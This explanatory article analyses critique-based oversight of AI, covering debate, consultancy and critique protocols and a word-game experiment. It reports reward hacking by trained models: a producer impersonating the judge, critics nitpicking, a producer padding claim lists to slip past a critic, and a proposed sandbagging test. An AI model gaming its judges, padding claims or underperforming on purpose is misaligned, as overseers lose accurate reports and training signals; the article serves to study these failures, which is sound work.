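# Incentives for abstention and over-output in critique-based oversight of AI outputs

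## What is critique-based oversight, and who can gain by saying too much or nothing?

Critique-based oversight is a way of training and checking AI models. One model produces an output, a second model looks for flaws in it, and a judge uses the second model's report to decide whether to accept the output. The judge may be a person or another AI model, often a weaker one. The verdict becomes a numerical reward, and training adjusts the models to increase it. The method is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems on tasks that their supervisors cannot fully check.

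### Why the judge needs help

Developers commonly train language models on judgements of the models' output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Newer variants use an AI judge instead of people. Either way, the training signal can only reflect what the judge notices. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the people who score answers cannot tell true from false, RLHF will train a model merely to sound truthful. The problem gets worse as models approach or pass human ability. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues worry that an AI research agent inside an AI company could sabotage the research, for example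 by producing false results.

Judges miss flaws for ordinary reasons. *evaluating oversight robustness with incentivized reward*, which reports a word-game experiment with deliberately flawed judges, gives the example of someone reviewing draft legislation. The reviewer may skim a long section or overlook a phrase that opens a loophole. Some problems appear only when two distant clauses are read together, so the work of a full check can grow with the square of the draft's length, or faster. Much of this work is searching for flaws, which a second model can do. Checking a bug that someone has pointed out is easier than finding it, and critique-based oversight depends on that difference. If a judge cannot confirm a flaw even after seeing it, the critic has only added another claim that the judge must take on trust.

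In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training systems both to answer questions and to point out flaws in answers, with further rounds to point out flaws in those criticisms. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to write critiques of summaries. People who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people without them.

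### Ten claims and time for three

Suppose an analyst writes a market report with ten factual claims, and the editor deciding whether to publish it has time to check only three. The analyst is the *producer* and the editor is the *judge*. A *claim* is any part of the output that someone could check separately. If one claim is false and the editor picks three at random, the *miss rate*, which is the probability that a false claim passes the check, is 70%. If two claims are false, both pass the check about 47% of the time.

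If a fact-checker, the *critic*, compares all ten claims with their sources and tells the editor that the growth figure in claim seven comes from the wrong year, the editor only has to check one source. The miss rate then depends mostly on how often the fact-checker overlooks a false claim. The fact-checker may also introduce a new kind of error, a *false alarm*, by objecting to a figure that was right.

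An analyst who submits a report without claims and a fact-checker who raises no objections are both practising *abstention*, which may be the right course when the evidence is thin. Pay can discourage it. Suppose the analyst earns a fee for every claim in a published report. Adding two plausible claims without sources makes the report worse, but it raises the expected fee if the editor misses such claims often enough. This is *over-output*, which means making more claims, or reporting more flaws, than one's evidence supports because the reward favours it. It is one form of *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward without improving the thing it stands for, or while making that thing worse.

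### One round of training

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran a loop of this kind at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems. One round goes as follows.

1. The producer receives a problem, reasons in private, and writes a visible solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic sees the problem and the solution, also reasons in private, and writes a critique. A word limit applies (50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run), with a penalty for exceeding it.
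3. The judge, a smaller model that stays fixed throughout, reads the whole exchange and decides whether the final answer is correct. It votes eight times independently.
4. The share of votes for the producer is the producer's reward, *r*. The critic receives 1 − *r*. If six of the eight votes go to the producer, the producer earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
5. The training algorithm updates the models to make higher-earning responses more likely.

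The system samples several alternative responses at one point in the exchange and continues each to a verdict to see which get more reward. The same model plays both roles under different prompts, so training in either role updates the same weights.

The researchers had an answer key but used it in these runs only for measurement. It let them detect reward hacking, which they counted as present when the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the key fell during training. In a comparison run without a critic, the producer learned to insert commentary that impersonated the judge, and reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The commentary appeared in about 90% of outputs less than a third of the way through training.

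### What a reward does to a model

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that has scored well. In this subject, saying that a reward rule gives a model an "incentive" to do something therefore means only that training under that rule makes the behaviour more likely. The model need not want the reward or know that it exists.

In the mathematics experiment, Kenton and colleagues told the critic to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training, but by late in training it rarely did and had begun to nitpick ambiguities in the wording of problems. A critic prompted to give the strongest evidence against the producer ended up behaving the same way. Both critics received the same reward, 1 − *r*, which determined their behaviour despite their different instructions. Rewards can also encourage honesty. A producer instructed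 to give wrong answers came to ignore that instruction and solve the problems, probably because correct solutions were the easier way to win.

Since every judge makes errors, a model that only maximises reward may learn to exploit them. A common brake is the KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie). It charges the model for moving away from a fixed reference model, usually the version with which training began. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the quantity to maximise as

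average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model),

where β sets the price of moving. A response that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference model incurs a charge of β times the natural logarithm of ten, or about 2.3β.

Another textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), explains that the optimum under this objective is the reference model tilted towards high-reward responses. Each response's old probability is multiplied by e^(reward/β), and the results are rescaled to sum to one. Suppose the analyst is a model that starts out writing a plain report ten times as often as a padded one, and that the padded one earns 0.5 more reward. With β at 0.1, the odds shift by a factor of e^5, about 148, and the trained model writes the padded report about fifteen times as often as the plain one. With β at 1, the factor is only 1.65, and the model still writes the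 plain report about six times as often. The penalty controls how strongly a difference in reward affects behaviour, but it doesn't change which response earns more, so a rule that rewards padding still encourages it.

In practice, the penalty sometimes does little to prevent reward hacking. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports training runs with β at five settings from 0 to 0.1, against a judge that gave verdicts without reasoning first. A stronger judge found similar reward hacking at every setting. The runs covered only one training judge and one trained model, but the result agrees with earlier work. Some developers leave the penalty out. The training method *DAPO* (2025) drops it because a model that learns long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway, but *DAPO* also takes its reward from an automatic check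 of the final answer rather than from a judge that the model could fool.

### Four protocols

Oversight protocols differ in who speaks to the judge and in who earns what.

Under direct judging, the producer delivers its output, nobody replies, and the judge's approval is the producer's reward. Ordinary RLHF works like this. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) models direct judging as a single argument for one side and calls it "Propaganda".

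Consultancy lets the producer argue for its output and the judge ask questions, but there is still no opponent. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a baseline and made their human consultants defend the wrong answer half the time, as a deliberate worst case of RLHF. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that when the producer could choose which answer to defend, judges were equally convinced whether it chose the right answer or the wrong one, so training the producer on such verdicts teaches it to repeat its mistakes.

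In single critique, a second model critiques the producer's output once, and the judge sees both texts before deciding. The critic's reward is a separate design choice. The critic can gain what the producer loses, as in the mathematics experiment, or it can be rewarded for the judge's approval of the critique itself or for agreement with an answer key where one exists. Saunders and colleagues used no reward and trained their critic to imitate critiques written by people.

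These choices matter because a judge can reject a bad output for a bad reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests the ability to tell that a solution is flawed separately from the ability to name the actual error. Part of its data consists of arguments that correctly classify a computer program as right or wrong but misidentify the errors in it. A critic rewarded only for the verdict could earn full reward for such an argument.

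In debate, two models argue against each other, and one's gain in reward is the other's loss. In the version of Irving and colleagues, both models state an answer, they take turns making short statements, and a person picks the winner. For example, if the question is where to go on holiday, one model says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. The judge follows this single line of argument instead of weighing every consideration about both places. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test in each setting. Debate and single critique can overlap. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues call their loop a debate even when the critic speaks only once, because the two rewards always sum to one.

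Judges have their own incentives in some of these protocols. Michael and colleagues scored each human judge by the base-two logarithm of the judge's final probability for the true answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. The penalty represented a real supervisor's limited time. Their judges reached 84% accuracy in debate and 74% in consultancy. Part of that gap comes from the design, since judges who hear both sides will usually do better than judges who hear only the wrong side half the time. Kenton and colleagues conceded in 2024 that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason.

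Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues prefer to compare protocols by the producer's reward, subtracting its score for defending the false answer from its score for defending the true one. If a judge believes an honest producer with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logarithms of these probabilities is about 0.29, so the producer scores higher by defending the true answer. This difference is a better guide to training than the judge's accuracy, because training follows the producer's reward. But it covers only one question with two possible answers, so it cannot show whether a producer makes ten claims when it can support only six, or makes none.

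### Four temptations

The producer and the critic each choose how much to say, and a reward rule can lead either one to say too much or too little.

| | Too much | Nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Producer** | Makes claims beyond its evidence. The rule behind it: reward rises with the number of accepted claims, and the check misses enough of the false ones. | Makes no claims. The rule behind it: an empty output earns more than the producer can expect from an output that the judge may reject. |
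| **Critic** | Reports flaws it cannot support. The rule behind it: the critic earns more whenever the judge believes a flaw or rejects the output, and false alarms cost little. | Reports no flaws. The rule behind it: a false alarm costs more than an uncertain flaw is likely to earn, or silence itself earns a reward. |

Fixing one bad incentive can create another. If the editor fines the fact-checker for every false alarm, the fact-checker will stop raising spurious objections but, if the fine is large enough, will also stop raising objections that are merely uncertain. A designer can also remove the option to stay silent. Saunders and colleagues made their critic write a critique of every answer, even a perfect one, and used a separate score for whether the answer had any flaws. This guarantees some false alarms unless the score filters them out.

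The producer's and critic's incentives also affect each other. A critic that has learned to stay quiet raises the miss rate, so the producer gains more from padding. If a critic objects to everything and the judge often believes it, any claim becomes risky for the producer and an empty report becomes attractive. A producer can even learn both to pad and to abstain under a single rule. In *evaluating oversight robustness with incentivized reward*, a producer trained against a critic learned to make either no claims or six, the most the game allowed.

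## Why did a model trained against a critic name either no targets or all of them?

The zero-or-six result comes from *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking*, posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2025. The project began in MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, under Julian Michael, the first author of the debate study with human judges. The project uses a method called sandwiching, in which a weak judge oversees a model on a task that a stronger judge can score correctly, and researchers measure how far the weak judge went wrong. The tasks where people most need help with oversight have no stronger judge, so the researchers chose a word game, where a computer can work out the right score and easily play thousands of rounds.

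### The game

CodeNames is a party game in which one player gives a one-word clue and a partner guesses which words on the table it refers to. In the simplified version, the table holds six good words and four bad ones, and only the first clue counts. The partner is a fixed embedding model, a program that turns each word into a list of numbers so that related words get similar lists. It guesses words from most to least similar to the clue and stops when it picks a bad one. The true score is the number of good words it has picked by then.

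Suppose the good words include "wave", "ship" and "whale", the bad words include "beach", and the producer gives the clue "ocean". If the guesser's order begins with wave, ship and beach, the true score is two. Some versions of the experiment require the producer to list its targets, the words it expects the guesser to pick. A producer that lists wave and ship has made two true claims. If it adds whale, it has made a false one, because the guesser stops at beach. Anyone with access to the guesser can expose the error with a single comparison showing that the guesser ranks beach closer to "ocean" than whale.

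The producer and the critic were both versions of Llama 2 7B, a small language model that Meta released in 2023. The researchers first fine-tuned them on random outputs in the right format, which taught the models how to answer but not which clue suits which table. These outputs used 3,587 clue words that had appeared in early training runs, such as "fruit", "music" and "ocean". In an earlier attempt with the whole Scrabble dictionary, the models had learned very slowly because most English words almost never make a good clue. The researchers then trained the models with RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares the reward of each sampled output with the average reward of the other samples. The final runs used roughly a hundred times as much data as the first attempts and still did not seem to have fully converged.

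### Judges with built-in flaws

The judge, which the post calls the overseer, is a short computer program that queries the guesser only about which of two words is closer to the clue. A robust judge makes enough queries to get the right answer. The researchers also wrote three flawed judges.

- The lazy judge skips two of the six good words, so it sometimes underrates a clue.
- The negligent judge skips two of the four bad words, so it sometimes overrates a clue. A weaker version skips only one.
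- The biased judge looks at every word but halves the similarity of two of the four bad words. It overrates clues about as often as the negligent judge does.

Each judge could work under three protocols. Under direct judging, the producer gives only a clue, and the judge estimates the clue's score. Under consultancy, the producer also lists its targets, and the judge decides whether the guesser will pick all of them. The judge then doesn't have to go through the good words, so laziness does no harm.

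The third protocol adds a critic, which trains alongside the producer and submits three critiques of each list. A critique has the form "the guesser will pick this bad word before that target". The judge checks the critiques and rejects the list if it judges any of them correct. The judge no longer has to go through the bad words, so negligence does no harm either. Bias still does harm, because the judge makes each comparison itself and gets some wrong.

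The researchers confirmed this by fixing all the random numbers and starting the redundant runs. When a protocol covered a judge's flaw, the first training steps were identical to those with a robust judge, and they stopped the run there. One run in their results can therefore represent several judges. They note that this part of the outcome follows from the code alone and doesn't depend on anything the models learned.

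The critic always submits exactly three critiques, while the producer can vary how many claims it makes. The zero-or-six pattern therefore occurs only in the producer's claims.

### Paying for a list of claims

Direct judging produces a number that can serve as the reward. Under the other two protocols, the judge only accepts or rejects the whole list, and the designer has to turn that verdict into a number. Because acceptance is all-or-nothing, the model loses the reward for the entire list if the judge learns that one target is false.

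The obvious rule gives a reward equal to the number of targets if the judge accepts the list and zero otherwise. Under this rule, a producer that has already named *k* correct targets gains one unit of reward if the next target is correct and loses *k* units if it is wrong. If the judge catches every error, adding a target raises the expected reward only when its chance of being right, given that the others are right, exceeds *k*/(*k* + 1). This threshold is one half for a second target, two thirds for a third, and five sixths for a sixth. When the researchers tried the rule, it produced cautious models that named a single target.

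They replaced it with a reward that grows exponentially with the number of targets, and they imposed three conditions on it.

1. The decision to name a particular word should depend as little as possible on how many words the producer has already named. There should be one "calibrated probability" that serves as the break-even point for every additional target.
2. A well-calibrated producer should earn, on average, roughly the true score of the game.
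3. The calibrated probability may change during training as the producer gets better at finding clues.

The first condition almost fixes the formula. What follows is a reconstruction from the stated conditions, and it leaves out the KL penalty, which the original derivation includes. Let *a*(*n*) be the reward for an accepted list of *n* targets, *r*(*n*) the reward for a rejected one, *c* the calibrated probability, and *q* the chance that all *n* targets named so far are right. If the producer stops, it expects

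*q* · *a*(*n*) + (1 − *q*) · *r*(*n*).

If it adds a target whose chance of being right is exactly *c*, it expects

*qc* · *a*(*n* + 1) + (1 − *qc*) · *r*(*n* + 1).

At the break-even point these have to be equal for every value of *q*. Setting *q* to zero shows that every rejected list must earn the same amount, *r*. The rest then simplifies to

*a*(*n*) = *r* + (*a*(0) − *r*) / *c*ⁿ.

Each additional target multiplies the margin of an accepted list over a rejected one by 1/*c*. If *c* is one half, the margin doubles with each target, so an accepted list of six targets has 64 times the margin of an empty one.

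On this reconstruction, any rule that meets the first condition in this form must give an empty list a higher reward than a rejected one. If the two rewards were equal, *a*(0) − *r* would be zero and no list of any length would have a margin.

The researchers reset the calibrated probability, *c*, for every batch of training examples to the average number of targets in the batch divided by six, the maximum. If the average is 4.5, *c* is three quarters and another accepted target multiplies the margin by only 1.33, but if the average is 1.5, *c* is one quarter and another target multiplies the margin by four. The adjustment thus discourages lists that are long or short on average. It doesn't stop a producer from splitting its outputs between the two extremes, because a batch in which half the lists are empty and half are full has the same average, and so the same *c*, as a batch in which every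 list has three targets.

### Rewarding the producer for fooling the judge

Even a flawed judge may do well in an experiment if the producer happens not to discover its flaws. To test for this, the researchers added an adversarial incentive, which gives the producer extra reward for outputs that the flawed judge rates higher than a flawless reference judge would. They took the idea from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. If the producer still performs well with this incentive, the oversight is probably robust.

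When the two judges agree, the incentive leaves the reward unchanged. An earlier version lacked this property and made training worse even under a robust judge. A simple formula that has it, again a reconstruction, is

judge's reward + strength × (judge's reward − reference reward).

Suppose the judge credits a clue with four words, the reference judge credits it with two, and the strength is 0.75. The producer earns 4 + 0.75 × (4 − 2) = 5.5. An honest clue that both judges credit with four words earns only 4.

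In runs with a critic, the reference judge ignores the critiques and checks the whole list against all the bad words, so it can recognise a false list that the critic failed to expose. The incentive applied only to the producer, so the critic got no reward for letting bad lists through.

### Results over 4,096 games

The researchers tested each trained producer on 4,096 random games. The table covers the runs with robust judges and the main runs with flawed judges.

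| Protocol | Judge | Adversarial strength | True score | Judge's score | Reference score | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judging | Robust | 0 or 0.75 | 3.29 | 3.29 | 3.29 | 100% |
| Direct judging | Lazy | 0 | 3.06 | 2.40 | 3.06 | 49% |
| Direct judging | Negligent | 0 | 2.78 | 4.22 | 2.78 | 43% |
| Direct judging | Negligent | 0.75 | 1.73 | 4.00 | 1.73 | 25% |
| Consultancy | Robust or lazy | 0 or 0.75 | 3.11 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 100% |
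| Consultancy | Negligent | 0 | 2.70 | 2.10 | 0.83 | 71% |
| Consultancy | Negligent | 0.75 | 2.35 | 2.04 | 0.57 | 67% |
| Critiques | Robust, lazy or negligent | 0 | 2.95 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 91% |
| Critiques | Robust, lazy or negligent | 0.75 | 2.87 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 91% |
| Critiques | Biased | 0 | 2.60 | 1.90 | 0.22 | 72% |
| Critiques | Biased | 0.75 | 2.40 | 2.12 | 0.27 | 65% |

The true score measures only the clue. Under consultancy and critiques, the other two scores equal the number of targets on the list if the judge accepts and zero otherwise. They also leave out the exponential scaling that the producer trained on. A clue worth three words scores zero in these columns if the producer named four. This is why even a robust judge under consultancy gives 1.46 while the true score is 3.11.

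Direct judging with a negligent judge showed ordinary reward hacking. The judge credited the producer with 4.22 words when the guesser picked 2.78. The adversarial incentive lowered the true score by more than a third but barely changed the judge's score. With the weaker form of negligence, a strength of 0.375 was enough to lower the true score by about 0.65 and the judge's score by about 0.05. Consultancy was more robust, and a loss of about 0.3 required the stronger form of negligence and a strength of 0.75.

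The critiques protocol looks best on this test. With a robust, lazy or negligent judge, the adversarial incentive lowered the true score by only 0.08 and left accuracy at 91%. The judge's score and the reference score both rose slightly, and the researchers' only explanation was that this might be random. With a biased judge, whose flaw the protocol does not cover, accuracy dropped to 72% without the incentive and 65% with it.

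### None or six

The researchers also played through examples and recorded their impressions of each producer. Under direct judging, the clues suited the guesser but seemed alien to a human reader. Under consultancy, the producer learned a strategy that people could follow, plausibly because it had to argue for its clue by naming targets. Under critiques, the producer named either no targets or all six, and its clues again seemed alien.

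According to *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking*, the producer benefits from naming all the targets because the more it names, the less likely the critic is to hit on a correct critique by chance. But when the producer cannot find a clue for six words, it earns more by admitting this and naming none.

A list with one target allows four critiques, one for each bad word, and the critic submits three. A list with six targets allows 24, and the critic still submits three, so it covers a smaller share of the possible critiques. But a longer list usually contains more false targets too, so more of the possible critiques are correct. Whether padding helps depends on which effect is larger.

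Because the reward is exponential, padding can raise a producer's expected reward even against a fairly good critic. Under the reconstruction above, with *c* at one half, a correct list of three receives an eighth of the margin of an accepted list of six. A producer whose clue supports three targets does better by naming all six if the critic misses more than about one padded list in eight. When the chance of getting six accepted is low enough, an empty list has the higher expected margin.

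### How many accepted lists were sound?

The post doesn't report how often the lists of six were right, but its results allow an estimate (the arithmetic is not the researchers' own). If every non-empty list has six targets, a judge's score of 0.78 means that 13% of all outputs (0.78/6) earned a reward for their targets, and a reference score of 0.24 means that 4% deserved one. The difference is nine percentage points, so about two thirds of the accepted six-target lists contained at least one false target.

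The reported accuracy of 91% supports the assumption. A robust judge that checks critiques never rejects a sound list, because a critique of a sound list is always wrong. It can err only by accepting a list whose flaw the critic missed, which happened in 9% of games. Those errors account for the whole gap of 0.54 between the judge's score and the reference score, and dividing that gap by 0.09 gives six targets per wrongly accepted list. Rounding in the published figures could bring that down to about 5.6, but nearly all of these lists would still be full. The adversarial run with the same judges also gives about six, so the producer padded its lists whether or not it had an extra reward for fooling the judge.

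The same calculation for consultancy with a negligent judge gives about 4.4 targets per wrongly accepted list. The training rewarded long lists there too, and the judge also missed errors, but the producer did not always name the maximum number of targets. Something about the critic therefore seems to matter, in addition to the reward formula and the missed errors. With a critic and a biased judge, the figure is six without the adversarial incentive and about 5.3 with it, so the all-or-nothing pattern may have been weaker in the run with the incentive.

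The 91% accuracy may overstate how well the critic performed. When the producer names no targets, the judge and the reference judge automatically agree, so the game counts as a correct verdict. The 87% of outputs that earned nothing for their targets include both empty and rejected lists, in unknown proportions. If none were empty, the critic exposed 87 of every 96 flawed lists, a miss rate of about 9%. If all were empty, it exposed no flawed lists, a miss rate of 100%. The table doesn't provide enough information to narrow this range.

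With the critic, wrong acceptances occurred in 9% of games, against 29% under consultancy with a negligent judge, but an accepted list was no more trustworthy. Under that form of consultancy, about 40% of accepted targets belonged to lists that were entirely right (0.83 out of 2.10). With the critic, the share was about 31% (0.24 out of 0.78), so anyone relying on the whole list would have been wrong more often than right. The share was lower partly because six claims are harder to get right together than three or four, and the reference judge fails a list for a single error.

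### What the padding damaged

The clues themselves were only slightly worse. The critiques protocol reached a true score of 2.95, about 5% below the 3.11 of consultancy with a robust judge, and slower learning may account for some of that gap. The producer took about 300 training steps to reach a true score of 2.7 with a critic and about 200 under consultancy. Both runs ended at 672 steps, with scores apparently still improving. If only the clue will be used, the critiques protocol did nearly as well as consultancy without depending on a judge that checks every bad word.

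The list of targets got worse by a much larger margin. The reference score, which credits only lists without an error, fell from 1.46 under consultancy to 0.24. There are only six good words on the table, so a producer that names six has listed them all. The list is then the same for every clue, and the judge can't use it to learn which words this clue is meant for. This may also be why the clues became alien again, since a producer that always names every good word isn't trained to match a clue to a chosen few.

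In the earlier example, the equivalent would be an analyst's report with a sound recommendation and a page of unreliable supporting claims. This matters little to an editor who only wants the recommendation, but it is a serious problem for one who prints the claims or uses them to decide how far to trust the recommendation.

The researchers count a model as a failure if it is much worse than the judge thinks. The run with a critic passes this test if the judge's score of 0.78 is compared with the true score of 2.95, because the producer's clues achieve more than the judge credits. But the judge's score is more than three times the reference score of 0.24, which is what the producer's lists deserve. The second comparison is better for assessing the claims, because both scores are for the same lists under the same rule.

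The critic also reduced the judge's work. Over training, a robust judge made an average of 8.96 comparisons per clue under direct judging, 4.52 under consultancy and 2.25 with a critic. The work grows with the number of good and bad words under direct judging, and with the number of targets and bad words under consultancy. With a critic it depends only on the number of critiques, so the researchers expect the reduction to be larger in bigger games. But this also means that six targets get no more checking than one, so each target gets less scrutiny when the model names more of them.

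### A search program with good critiques

Before training language models, the researchers tested the game with a simpler substitute, a search program called a best-of-N oracle. It draws N random clues, chooses the targets and critiques that would get each clue the highest reward, and picks one of the clues with the best result. They compared its results at an optimisation strength of 8, where its true scores were closest on average to those of the trained models.

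With well-chosen critiques and a robust, lazy or negligent judge, the oracle's true score, judge's score and reference score were all 3.07, and the judge was right every time. All-or-nothing acceptance with three critiques is therefore compatible with honest lists of the right length, at least when the critic finds the flaw. Such a critic needs only one correct critique to get a padded list rejected, so the producer gains nothing by padding.

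The comparison does not show that the critic caused the whole gap, because the oracle also chose its targets with full information about what the guesser would do, while the trained producer had to estimate this. Consultancy with a robust judge gives a rough measure of how much that matters, since it involves no critic and lets no error through. Under that arrangement, the oracle's judge gave it 3.11, the same as its true score, while the trained producer's judge gave only 1.46 for clues that were just as good. More than half of the gap between 3.07 and 0.78 could therefore come from the producer having to estimate which of its claims are true.

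The oracle was no safer against the flaw that critics do not cover. With a biased judge, its true score was 2.25 and the judge's score was 4.21, and the adversarial incentive cut the true score to 1.16. The trained models lost much less. The researchers suspect that the oracle's search was better at exploiting noise in the embedding model, picking clues that happened to be oddly similar to particular words.

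### How firm is the finding?

The zero-or-six pattern is one item in a list of qualitative impressions. The post does not report how many lists had each number of targets, or any repeat of the run with a different random seed. The arithmetic above supports the claim that wrongly accepted lists were full, but it cannot show how often the producer named no targets, because an empty list and a rejected one both add zero to the scores.

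The cause is less certain than the pattern because the researchers ran no ablations. They did not test whether the pattern would disappear if they changed the number of critiques, the rate at which the reward grows or the reward for an empty list. They attribute the pattern to the critic's chance of success and the reward for admitting failure, but the way they reset the calibrated probability may also have contributed. Any of these could be the main cause. The small size of the game may also matter, since the limit is six and the table has six good words, which makes the longest list the easiest one to write.

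### Why a critique could never be too good

A commenter on the post pointed out that the word game is easier to judge than debates and critiques on ordinary questions. On ordinary questions, a critic can often raise a compelling objection to a true argument, and the producer may be unable to refute it in the time available. This can't happen in the word game, because the true score depends on the bad word closest to the clue, and the strongest critique names that same word. A critique that persuades a judge that compares words correctly is therefore right. The commenter thought this helps explain why the adversarial incentive had so little effect under the critiques protocol.

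As a remedy, the commenter suggested adding neutral words to the table, which would do no harm if the guesser picked them. If the judge could check only a few words to see whether they were neutral or bad, a critic could make a good clue look worse than it is. One of the researchers replied that the biased judge might already cover this case, since a critique is "too good" when the judge overestimates how close a bad word is to the clue. But the biased judge in the experiment halves the similarity of some bad words to the clue, so it dismisses valid critiques and accepts lists it should reject. None of the reported runs had a judge that accepted invalid critiques.

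The commenter also wanted a test for sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. The adversarial incentive rewards outputs that seem better than they are. A sandbagging test would instead lower the reference score as far as possible while keeping the judge's score above some minimum. The commenter expected a consultant trained this way to exploit the judge's laziness, which had done no harm under consultancy in the reported runs. The researcher was interested but thought catching sandbagging would require an example of the same base model doing better on the task.

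## How many claims pay when the critic sometimes misses a flaw?

The word-game paper gives two reasons for the zero-or-six pattern. A long list is harder for the critic to hit by chance, and an empty list earns more than a rejected one. A small model of the producer's choice shows how well each reason explains the pattern. The model is not from the paper and omits much of the game, including the KL penalty, and its numbers are illustrations rather than estimates.

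### The chance that a claim survives

A claim survives the check if it is true, or if it is false and the critic misses it. Let *p*ₙ be the probability that the *n*th claim is true and *m* the miss rate. The claim then survives with probability

*q*ₙ = *p*ₙ + (1 − *p*ₙ)*m*.

If a claim is as likely to be false as true and the critic misses 60% of false claims, it survives with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8.

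In the model, true claims always pass, each claim is true or false independently of the others, and the critic misses each false claim independently. Under all-or-nothing acceptance, every claim has to pass, so the list's chance of acceptance is the product of the *q*'s, the individual claims' chances of passing. A rejected list earns zero.

Adding the *n*th claim multiplies the list's chance of acceptance by *q*ₙ, which is at most one. The claim therefore increases the expected reward only if it multiplies the reward for an accepted list by more than 1/*q*ₙ.

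### Rewards that grow by addition or by multiplication

If an accepted list earns one unit per claim, the *n*th claim raises the reward by a factor of *n*/(*n* − 1). It pays only if

*q*ₙ > (*n* − 1)/*n*.

The same rising threshold made producers in the word game cautious, but here the critic's misses help the producer. A fourth claim is worth adding only if it survives with probability above 0.75. Against a perfect critic, the claim must therefore be true with probability above 0.75, but if the critic misses 60% of flaws, a probability above 0.375 is enough.

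The rising bar may also explain why those producers stopped at a single target, although a good clue typically supports about three. Early in training, the clue bears little relation to the table, so the guesser is about equally likely to rank the ten words in any order. A randomly chosen good word then ranks above all four bad words with probability 1/5. If it does, a second good word also ranks above them with probability 1/3, which is below the bar of 1/2. At this stage a producer does best by naming one target, so it gets little practice at finding clues for two.

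Suppose instead that the reward is *b*ⁿ for some number *b* above one, as in the formula that replaced the linear rule. Every claim now multiplies the reward by *b*, so the *n*th claim pays only if

*q*ₙ > 1/*b*.

This threshold stays the same however many claims are already on the list. The same is true of an accumulator bet, in which every leg has to win. If each leg multiplies the stake by 1.91, adding a leg with more than a 52.4% chance of winning raises the expected payout, however many legs the bet already has.

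Under either rule, a producer can go through its claims from most to least probable and stop at the first one that fails to clear the bar. Later claims are less likely to survive and the bar never falls, so they would fail too. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a textbook chapter on when to stop, proves that looking one step ahead is optimal in such problems if the number of steps is finite.

The two rules differ most when all the claims on a list are equally likely to survive. With a survival chance of 0.7 per claim, three claims are optimal under the linear rule, because 0.7 is above the minimum chance that justifies a third claim (0.667) but below the minimum for a fourth (0.75). Under the exponential rule with *b* = 1.5, the expected reward for *n* claims is (1.5 × 0.7)ⁿ, or 1.05ⁿ, which grows with each claim up to the maximum. If the survival chance is 0.64, the expected reward is 0.96ⁿ,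 which is highest at zero claims. The best number under the exponential rule is therefore either zero or the maximum, which economists call a corner solution, except at the exact break-even point, where every number earns the same.

### Six claims of declining quality

Real claims vary in how likely they are to be true. Suppose a producer can make six claims, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.70, 0.50, 0.35 and 0.20, and that *b* is 1.5, so the bar is 0.667.

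| Claims made | Chance that the last claim is true | Chance that it survives if *m* = 0.6 | Expected reward, perfect critic | Expected reward, *m* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 1.82 | 2.07 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 1.91 | 2.74 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.43 | 3.28 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 3.64 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 3.72 |

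Against a perfect critic, the producer does best with three claims. Against a critic that misses 60% of false claims, all six pay. The judge then accepts the list about 33% of the time, although it is free of errors only about 2% of the time, so roughly one accepted list in seventeen is sound. (In the word game, about a third of the accepted lists were sound, so the example exaggerates the damage.)

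The optimal number of claims rises gradually from three to six as the critic misses more false claims. A fourth claim raises the expected reward once the miss rate passes 33%, a fifth once it passes 49%, and a sixth once it passes 58%. Under a linear reward, the optimal number is less sensitive to the miss rate. It is four at a miss rate of 60%, and a sixth claim raises the expected reward only if the critic misses more than 79% of false claims.

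Misses also make training distinguish less between good and bad claims. A miss rate of *m* multiplies every difference in the chance of being true by 1 − *m*, so the best and worst claims in the example differ by 0.75 in their chance of being true but by only 0.30 in their chance of surviving. As the miss rate rises, the producer's situation approaches the case of equal claims, where only zero or the maximum number of claims can be optimal.

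But the sixth claim adds only 0.07 to the expected reward. A difference that small would not reliably move a producer from five claims to six, especially with a KL penalty. Nearly all the wrongly accepted lists in the word game were full, so some stronger pressure probably led the producer to fill them.

### Is the padding reward hacking?

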